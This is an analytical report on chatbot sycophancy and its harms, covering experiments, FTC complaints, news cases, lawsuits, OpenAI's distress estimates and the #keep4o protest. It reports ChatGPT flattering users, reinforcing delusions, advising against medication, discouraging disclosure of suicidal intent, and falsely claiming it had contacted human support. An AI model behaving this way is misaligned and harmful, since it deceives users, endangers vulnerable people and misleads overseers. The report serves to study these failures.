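People usually complain about a product when it seems to work badly, and a flattering chatbot seems to work well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results later.

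In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read either a reply that defended them or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

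The table shows how much the sycophantic replies shifted people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones:

| Outcome | Reading a reply, tone varied (804 people) | Reading a reply, stated author varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
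| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back. They also trusted the chatbot more, became surer of themselves, and were less inclined to apologize. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

The first experiment also compared a warm, human-sounding tone with a neutral one, and the tone made no measurable difference to how strongly people felt they were right. In April 2025, users complained mostly about ChatGPT's gushing tone. A chatbot that endorsed everything in a neutral tone would give them much less to complain about, but it might mislead them just as much.

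These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from people disliking being told off rather than liking flattery. Willingness to come back was also only an intention stated after one session, but it fits OpenAI's A/B test of the April update, in which people did come back more often.

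### Misled without noticing

Flattery can also harm users without their noticing. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas for the other. Both chatbots used the same OpenAI model and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but only one had instructions to be sycophantic.

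The researchers scored each repair by how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

(*F*ₛ − *F*₀) ÷ (*F*₁ − *F*₀)

*F* is a standard measure of how well a program sorts data into categories. *F*₀ is the faulty program's score, *F*ₛ is the score after the student's repairs, and *F*₁ is the score with every planted error fixed. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

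Afterward, the researchers asked the 24 students how the two chatbots had differed. Only seven described anything related to agreement. Five mentioned other things, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 had noticed no difference, so 17 (71%) had missed the sycophancy. The students also did not rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful or reliable than the other.

Students thought they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot, but some attributed the difference to themselves. One blamed their own uninformed questions for how badly the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone. Users who blame themselves in this way have no reason to complain to OpenAI.

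The 71% comes from only 24 students, so the true share for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. A study this small could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. People might notice sycophancy more easily after weeks of use than after 15 minutes. On the other hand, these students had just used two chatbots one after the other, while most people have nothing to compare ChatGPT with.

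### Belief, privacy and death

The participants in these experiments were not in crisis. Someone who is developing a delusion has a further reason not to complain, because the chatbot's agreement looks like confirmation. The people who emailed Altman in March 2025 to report that ChatGPT was explaining the universe to them were happy with it.

Some users took their doubts to ChatGPT. One man, who said he had no history of psychosis, noticed that the chatbot was harming him but objected only to the chatbot. In logs he later gave Futurism, he repeatedly asked whether his discoveries were real and whether he was "crazy", and ChatGPT kept telling him that they were real. When he asked if it realized what this was doing to him psychologically, it acknowledged that it was affecting his mind and his sense of identity, and added, "You are not crazy. You are not alone."

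The conversations were also private. PolitiFact quotes the psychotherapist Grace Berman, who described "mass scale emotional disclosures to systems that were never designed to be clinicians". A user loses nothing by posting a screenshot about a joke business, but a user in a breakdown would have to show strangers, and possibly an employer, what they had written at their worst. Some people want to delete the conversation altogether. In FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, a bereaved parent says ChatGPT wrote something abhorrent to them after their son's funeral. The parent immediately deleted the app and all the conversations, but still had screenshots.

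A user who has died can't complain. Relatives can complain only if they know the conversations exist and can open them. The user may have hidden both their use of the chatbot and their distress.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were routine, but a few alleged delusions or another mental crisis. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on a separate request for about one year of complaints, which returned 93. Many of these were also routine, from people who couldn't cancel a subscription, had paid a fake ChatGPT site, or had followed bad advice on feeding a puppy.

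In March 2025, a Utah woman in her fifties complained on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping this. She had not raised it with OpenAI because she was "unable to find a contact number for the company".

OpenAI had a help center, but this mother was looking for a phone number in an emergency. To use the thumbs-down button, she would have had to find the right reply in her son's chats.

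Her complaint described almost the same fault as the best-known screenshot of the April outcry, in which ChatGPT congratulated an invented patient for stopping medication. Her complaint was about a real person, and she made it at least four weeks before the screenshot appeared. News outlets covered the screenshot within a day, but Gizmodo did not publish her complaint until after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

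She may never have received an answer from the FTC either. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to every complaint but uses complaints to spot trends and decide what to investigate. The spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using these complaints to investigate any AI service.

Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints. In one, a user in Pennsylvania with a chronic illness had asked ChatGPT in early April to save some writing. It falsely replied that it had passed the problem to human support staff, that it was contacting them every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming. The user had tried to reach OpenAI through the product and, for a time, believed they had succeeded.

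ChatGPT convinced a user in Virginia for several weeks that they were a target for assassination. The user sent a complaint to an agency that does not settle individual cases. As remedies, they asked for an investigation of their logs, contact from a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgment and compensation. They wanted OpenAI to treat the complaint "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report". In the terms of the UN Guiding Principles, it is a grievance.

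Five of the eight complaints date from February to April 2025, and in all five the trouble began before the April update. If these complaints are accurate, withdrawing that update could not have fixed the fault these people described.

People outside the FTC cannot easily check the complaints because the agency removed the names before releasing them. Some complaints also rest on poor evidence. Two complainants reported that ChatGPT had admitted to being programmed to deceive people or to put the brand before its customers. These admissions prove very little, because ChatGPT lacks information about what OpenAI's staff decided and tends to agree with accusations when users press it.

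Other complaints are hard to take literally. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint", and ended by asking for help and saying they felt very alone. The complaint may be good evidence that the user was unwell after weeks of using ChatGPT, but an official who sorts complaints by the wrong they allege could easily dismiss it as a weak claim of theft.

### Nearly 50 cases in the newspaper

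In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. ChatGPT had assured a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and persuaded a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet.

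Some of the leads came from users following ChatGPT's own advice. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, the chatbot repeatedly told people in distress or caught up in conspiracy theories to email Kashmir Hill, one of the two reporters, describing her as "empathetic" and "grounded". A user who would never have complained about ChatGPT might therefore write to her, and she could recognize the message as evidence of a problem.

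The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police about his discovery and got no answer. He later looked for help on social media. On Reddit he met Etienne Brisson, who recognized the pattern because his own uncle had been through a similar psychosis. The public forum helped Brooks by leading him to someone who understood, which did not require OpenAI to read anything. Time reported that at least one support group had formed for people whose lives began to spiral after they talked to AI.

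Three of the newspaper's roughly 50 cases ended in death, but that 6% isn't a reliable death rate for people who have a crisis while using ChatGPT. Reporters hear more often about severe cases, and someone who recovered in a week may never have told anybody. No one knows how many similar cases the newspaper missed. The count does establish that the problem went well beyond one or two people, and reporters had been able to question those involved, which nobody could do with the FTC's redacted complaints.

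### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He died on 11 April, according to the newsletter AI Humanist.

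His case became widely known on 26 August 2025, when his family sued OpenAI and Altman. Arshad (2025) reported the allegations in Fortune, including claims that harmful conversations had gone on for months and that ChatGPT kept him from reaching out to people close to him. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a fault that no single screenshot could have shown.

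Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide on 4 February 2025. She left hundreds of pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which she called Harry. Giacomazzo writes in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Rottenberg had discussed increasingly serious suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT while hiding much of her distress from her family, friends and therapist. ChatGPT also helped her edit a farewell note.

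Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, made the case public in a 2025 essay. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* summarizes her account, in which the chatbot, Harry, said many of the right things but "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". Many of its replies might therefore have looked kind and sensible in a screenshot. Reiley attributes the harm to how readily the chatbot accommodated her daughter's wish that nobody should know.

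None of these deaths happened while the flattering April 2025 update was in use, though people often discuss them together. Rottenberg died before OpenAI had released even the March version. Raine died 13 days before the April update began to reach users. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas whose family is also suing OpenAI, died in July, more than two months after the company withdrew the update. According to PolitiFact, his family says his conversations became intense and emotional after the release of GPT-4o. If ChatGPT contributed to these deaths, the cause lasted much longer than the five days users were posting about.

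Lawsuits and newspapers were open to people whom the screenshots had missed, but these cases also needed someone able to pursue them. Raine's parents found lawyers, and Reiley could write for national publications. A family without money, English or the password to a phone might never see the same evidence, even if it was within reach.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI has far better data than any reporter. On 27 October 2025, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, it published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* lists the three main estimates for a single week: 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

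Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The percentages therefore correspond to

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000

people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

people in each of the other two groups. Adding the three groups gives 2.96 million, but this is only an upper limit. Briefly's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* passes on the company's caution that the groups may overlap. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million.

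When a condition is this rare, small detection errors matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A method that finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else will report about 0.07%, and more than half of the people it counts will have been flagged by mistake. A method could also miss people, since someone may be very ill and write nothing that shows it.

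The figures also describe a later product, since OpenAI's staff analyzed conversations after the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. OpenAI had not been searching conversations for signs of distress that spring, so no comparable estimate exists for the April update or the March version. No newer estimate seems to have replaced these figures.

The FTC had received 200 complaints about ChatGPT in more than two and a half years, and only a few were about a mental crisis. OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of users showed possible signs of one in a single week. Many of them lived outside the United States, and many may have had no complaint about ChatGPT, but anyone counting complaints would still have vastly underestimated the distress among its users.

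### Signs of distress and their causes

None of this shows that ChatGPT made 560,000 people ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* notes that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies". Any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic, manic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to it.

To find out how many cases ChatGPT caused, one would need to know how many of the same people would have shown the same signs without it. If *p* is the observed share, *p*₀ is the share without ChatGPT, and *N* is the number of users, the number of extra cases is

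*N*(*p* − *p*₀)

With *p* at 0.07%, a *p*₀ of 0.06% would mean 80,000 extra cases a week, and a *p*₀ of 0.07% would mean none. Nobody knows *p*₀, and it could even be higher than *p* if talking to ChatGPT calms more people than it unsettles.

Long conversations could also be an effect of the illness, since a person who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to ChatGPT through the night. The study that OpenAI ran with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, but it did not settle which caused the other. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it was too early for definitive data on how often such crises happen, and Time noted that "AI psychosis" was not a formal diagnosis.

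Yet OpenAI's point is a weaker defense than it may seem, because a chatbot can be at fault for encouraging an illness that it did not cause. If the Utah complaint is accurate, the son was already delusional, and his mother objected that ChatGPT was making things worse. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5 to 15% of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people, most of whom would never show up in a weekly count of visible symptoms.

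Outsiders can at least test how the chatbot behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT's chat window for half of the conversations, and the researchers used the version OpenAI offers to software developers for the other half. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviors such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. In the chat window, GPT-4o's harmful behaviors, weighted by strength, were about three times as frequent as GPT-5's.

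Tests like these can reveal faults that take many messages to appear, without waiting for a victim to come forward. Because the user is a machine, they don't measure what happens to real people. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' reports for that information.

### Reiley's request for the chats of the dead

On 9 October 2026, Reiley argued in Vanity Fair that researchers should have access to the conversations of users who have died, and criticized Altman for refusing to release them without the users' consent. When the magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked about suicide and chatbots, Altman answered that these were some of the hardest questions OpenAI faced and that "experts also aren't sure what to do". According to Giacomazzo, Reiley called this "either disingenuous or misinformed" because researchers had been saying loudly that they needed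 the data. She also found the appeal to privacy "a little rich" from an industry that relies on personal information.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri expressed sympathy for the family and said the company was continuing to strengthen its safeguards with advice from clinicians. Reiley had also given ChatGPT the manuscript of her book about Sophie and asked it to judge its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that its failures did not prove it had caused her death. Its answer is weak evidence for the same reason as the confessions in the FTC complaints, even if the verdict is right.

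Altman's concern for privacy deserves more weight than Reiley gives it. Sophie Rottenberg had hidden these thoughts from almost everyone, and she can no longer say whether strangers may read them. The chats may also describe living relatives and friends. If people knew that researchers might read their conversations after they died, some would stop confiding in ChatGPT. That might hurt people who have nobody else to talk to, though it might also lead some of them to see a doctor.

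But a rule that requires consent from the dead excludes the people who can no longer complain, and leaves OpenAI as the main judge of what went wrong. OpenAI could ask users for consent in advance, as countries do for organ donation, or let families decide and give researchers access only under strict confidentiality. Families like Reiley's who already have the conversations can share them without OpenAI. The company's help matters most when relatives have no access or never knew the person used ChatGPT.

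Researchers also could not establish cause from the chats of the dead alone. If they found flattery in nine out of ten of those chats, they would still need to know how common it was in the chats of similar users who had been just as distressed but survived. OpenAI could ask the survivors for permission to use their chats.

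## When users demanded GPT-4o back, August 2025 to March 2026

The April outcry came mostly from people who found ChatGPT too flattering. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and people who had liked the old model's warmth asked for it back on Reddit and X. Altman agreed in about a day. Six months later OpenAI retired GPT-4o, even though the protesters were by then posting more than ever.

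### Removed on Thursday, promised back on Friday

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August. When an account received the new model, GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from its menu, and old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. OpenAI mentioned its plan to remove the old models only in passing during the launch broadcast, while an employee had GPT-5 write a "eulogy" for them, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*.

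Some users complained about disrupted work, while others grieved. One user, who had chosen GPT-4o for ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, canceled a subscription and asked what kind of corporation "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". A Reddit user who had thought of GPT-4o as a best friend wrote, "Now it's just gone, feels like someone died." Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reprints both posts from The Verge. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes another Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

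Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit on Friday 8 August. The loss of GPT-4o was the most common theme, and TechRadar's *'We hear you'* quotes a user who wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". At about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, Altman posted, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to support it. The post came about 25 hours after GPT-5's launch, judging by the time stamps on Willison's blog.

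Altman also wrote on X that day that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" on Thursday because of a fault in the system for choosing between models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 12 August he announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model.

The protest's effect is much clearer here than in April. OODAloop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco* quotes The Verge's report that Altman decided to restore the model after users protested on Reddit and X. OpenAI (2026) later also attributed the decision to "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users". But Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT‑5 rollout was botched* pointed out that GPT-4o now cost $20 a month, so people who could not pay had lost it for good.

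Users also got OpenAI to commit to giving notice before removing old models. Turley made the commitment in an interview with Heath (2025), *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, where he called the removal "a miss." Ordinary subscribers got this kind of predictability only after an outcry, though Turley said in a part of the interview that TechYes reproduces that OpenAI already gave it to business customers.

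### Altman on attachment and fragile users

On 10 August Altman wrote a long post on X about the reaction, which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces. He described it as his current thinking, not OpenAI's official position. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and said their attachment to the models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

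He then wrote that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction, and that ChatGPT should not reinforce their delusions. He worried more about subtler cases, in which a person might feel better after each conversation while ChatGPT nudged them away from their long-term well-being, or might want to use it less but feel unable to. This answered the April warnings much more fully than "annoying" had. He wrote it two days after promising to restore the model that had raised these worries.

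Altman also met ten reporters for dinner in San Francisco on 14 August. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman said the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had overlooked the bonds some people had formed with the old models. When asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o, he said "not an ounce of that".

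Altman estimated that "way under 1 percent" of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. That would be fewer than 7 million of the 700 million weekly users that Willison cites, though *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* suggested it could still mean tens of millions. In Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is very worried there are people who actually*, he describes hundreds of millions of others who had no such bond but had got "very used to" a chatbot that validated and supported them. About an hour before the dinner, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to make it warmer, which Turley said the company had tried to do without making it sycophantic.

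### Emotional messages and the safety router

Subscribers who had GPT-4o back soon found that a different model sometimes answered them instead. On 2 September OpenAI had announced a system that would send some conversations to a more careful model, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but by the end of the month Turley was describing a wider use, for any "sensitive or emotional topics", as The Decoder reported.

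The system, which users called the safety router, chose a model for each message, so ChatGPT might answer one message with GPT-4o, the next with a version of GPT-5, and then return to GPT-4o. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" and that the aim was to give answers in line with the Model Spec (quoted in Willison, 2025). Paying users objected that they had not agreed to the switching and could not turn it off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

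An off switch would have weakened the safeguard, because a person caught up in a delusion may be especially likely to use it. But users reported that the system also took over in much milder cases, such as when they complained about work or wrote fictional violence for Dungeons & Dragons. For someone who wanted a steady conversation partner, the tone could change just as the subject became personal.

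On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax its restrictions in most cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Verified adults would get erotica around December. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes his promise of a new version, within weeks, with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o". Thirteen days later OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. The company may have become better at responding to such users, but readers could not tell from the word "mitigate" how many there still were.

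The promised version was GPT-5.1. OpenAI staff went to Reddit in November to answer questions about it and drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, mostly over the router and GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that the staff answered only a small fraction of the comments. One user asked why OpenAI was "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and only wanted to vent. OpenAI replied that it had "a lot of feedback to work on" and that downvotes had hidden some of its answers (Reddit collapses unpopular comments).

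### What the #keep4o posts asked for

Three studies of the protest counted posts rather than people, and they covered different periods and languages. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of content. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, for example in creative work, and 27% described attachment to it. Of the 192 posts about practical dependence, 93 also expressed attachment. Almost 59% of all posts contained none of the ten kinds of content.

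Lai also asked what turned private loss into a demand for rights. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Among posts that explicitly described losing a choice, 30.6% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The ratio is

0.306 ÷ 0.149 ≈ 2.05

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.42 to 2.97. Grief and betrayal showed no clear link with lost choice. This suggests that people objected to OpenAI's way of making the change as well as to the change itself. But a post about losing a choice is already close to one about a right to choose, so part of the link may come from the wording.

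Reactions also differed by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese view of the self as more bound up with others. The sample is small for a claim about two cultures, and the coding rules put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. Still, the comparison shows that a study of English posts alone would miss much of the grief.

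The largest study covers the whole period. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. That is almost ten posts per account. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sort them by content. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 27,560 made a demand. Many made more than one:

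| Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond and take responsibility | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering its behavior, for example with the router | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as deluded, addicted or fake | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
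| Preserve the model or release it for independent use | 4% |
| Compensate users or otherwise repair their losses | 1% |

These figures are provisional. Wu has checked only how posts were sorted by users' reasons, using 200 posts, five AI models and one human coder, and has not yet checked how they were sorted by demand. One account could also contribute hundreds of posts. If the ranking holds, protesters asked for answers slightly more often than they asked for GPT-4o back, and hardly any asked for money. A promise to restore GPT-4o could not satisfy those who wanted to know how OpenAI makes such decisions.

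Few protesters discussed leaving. Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify. Lai suggests this was because many users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so switching to a competitor would have meant losing it. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For users who felt this way, complaining was the only choice left.

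### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Protesters often said that GPT-4o had understood them and that its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested part of this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote one side of 14 conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each conversation had ten messages, and the researchers sent them five times to each of three OpenAI models, which gave 2,100 replies. An automated system then scored the replies from 1 to 10:

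| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but somewhat more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The gap in crisis recognition was wider than average when a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice about panic attacks, though, scoring 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68.

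Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed the change, but their test can't show this for ChatGPT. They tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer API, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in the app. They also instructed all three models to "be warm", which could easily have hidden the difference users complained about. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system is a product of the first author's company.

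Users were right to complain about GPT-5's manner. Turley conceded that the model was "just very to the point", and OpenAI changed it within a week. These scores don't support the stronger claim that only GPT-4o could recognize and respond to people's feelings. A reply can feel warm and still fail to recognize that a teenager is in danger. Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations also suggest that some of what users missed about GPT-4o was the fault people had complained about in April.

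### Retired on 15 days' notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and most had moved to GPT-5.2. It also credited the protesters with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in which users could set the level of warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users".

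The protesters had reason to think GPT-4o would stay available longer. In 2025 OpenAI said it had "no plans to sunset GPT-4o", according to PWS's *Sam Altman to host AI town hall asks builders to submit questions*. Less than a month later it announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest, the developer version that matched the model in ChatGPT. One developer asked on X how anyone could trust a roadmap that changed so fast.

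Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people and reported that some were trying to rebuild their companions through OpenAI's service for developers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available there, but Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February and that the newest fixed version dated from November 2024. People who missed GPT-4o as it was in 2025 therefore could not get quite the same model.

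OpenAI switched GPT-4o off in ChatGPT on the announced day, and this time Altman did not bring it back. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* found many users upset and the #keep4o campaign still running.

### Why the protest won in August and lost in February

In Wu's data, #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement in February, yet the protesters won less than they had in August. The hashtag was new in August, when many people complained on Reddit without it, so the total outcry may still have been larger then.

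In August OpenAI had also made an obvious mistake by removing the model overnight. Altman could admit a bad rollout and restore the model without promising to keep it forever. For the February removal, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. Protesters could argue that this was not "plenty", but they could no longer complain of an overnight removal.

The August protest also had a broader base. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Reddit posts before and after OpenAI's releases and found that GPT-5 had the worst reception. The share of negative posts rose 10.3 percentage points, and the positive share fell 3.5. People complained about broken writing and coding routines as well as lost companions. Many of those complaints faded after GPT-5.1. It is reasonable to infer that people with practical complaints had mostly adapted by February, leaving only the most attached users to protest.

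Money may have influenced OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that users were canceling, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. Yet Altman told reporters that week that ChatGPT was setting a new record for users every day, so the cancellations can't have done much visible damage. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers it lost in either month.

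OpenAI's own stated reason was low use, and the 0.1% figure needs some care. The company did not say how many users it was counting. Quiroz-Gutierrez's 100,000 people would imply 100 million daily users, while 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported in October would be 800,000. More importantly, free users could not choose GPT-4o. If, to take an invented figure, 5% of users had access to it, the share among those who could choose it would be

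0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

which is still small, but 20 times larger. Nor had small numbers stopped OpenAI from acting in April, when only a tiny fraction of users had posted complaints.

The lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns probably made it harder for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The Raine family sued 18 days after Altman promised to restore the model, and other families followed. OpenAI had already presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so continuing to sell the older model would have been awkward to explain in court. OpenAI's retirement notice does not mention the cases, and no public evidence shows that they were the deciding reason.

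Advance notice and low usage are the best-supported explanations, because Altman had promised in August to watch usage and to warn people before any removal. The protesters had won GPT-4o's return on those terms, so OpenAI could remove it again without breaking its promise.

### Two readings of the protest

On a sympathetic reading, the August protest was a chance for users overlooked in the April outcry to be heard. People who relied on GPT-4o for comfort, or to organize their thoughts, had watched more technical users decide what was wrong with it. "Not all of your users are corporate or coders," one told Altman on Reddit, in a post quoted by Futurism. Even someone who thinks this reliance is unwise can see that ending it overnight was careless. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that losing such support without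 warning could hurt people who already relied on it.

A darker interpretation is that GPT-4o had made people dependent on it, and their dependence then protected it from removal. Roon, the OpenAI employee, wrote in August that he had received messages pleading for the model's return and that many were "clearly written by 4o", which he found "a bit hair raising". Another X user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written the messages. Neither offered evidence, and a person who drafts a plea with a chatbot may still mean it. Naito argues more carefully that once many people are attached to a model, even a change meant to protect them looks like the loss of a companion, so a company may keep an unsafe model longer than it should.

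It's impossible to tell from the posts alone which reading is right. Someone GPT-4o had helped through a depression and someone it had cut off from friends might both write that they had lost the only one who understood them, and both kinds of people were probably posting. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggested that people may like a chatbot that serves them badly, so the protesters' gratitude is weak evidence that GPT-4o benefited them. It isn't evidence of harm either.

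Many protesters objected to how others described them. Of the posts Wu studied that made a demand, about 13% (3,563) rejected claims that users were deluded or addicted, or that their posts were spam or came from fake accounts. Daring Fireball, for example, said that people who called GPT-4o their partner or soul "need help". In November, Roon wrote in a post he later deleted that he hoped the model "dies soon". Altman was gentler in a later reply to Elon Musk, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, saying that some users "may be in very fragile mental states".

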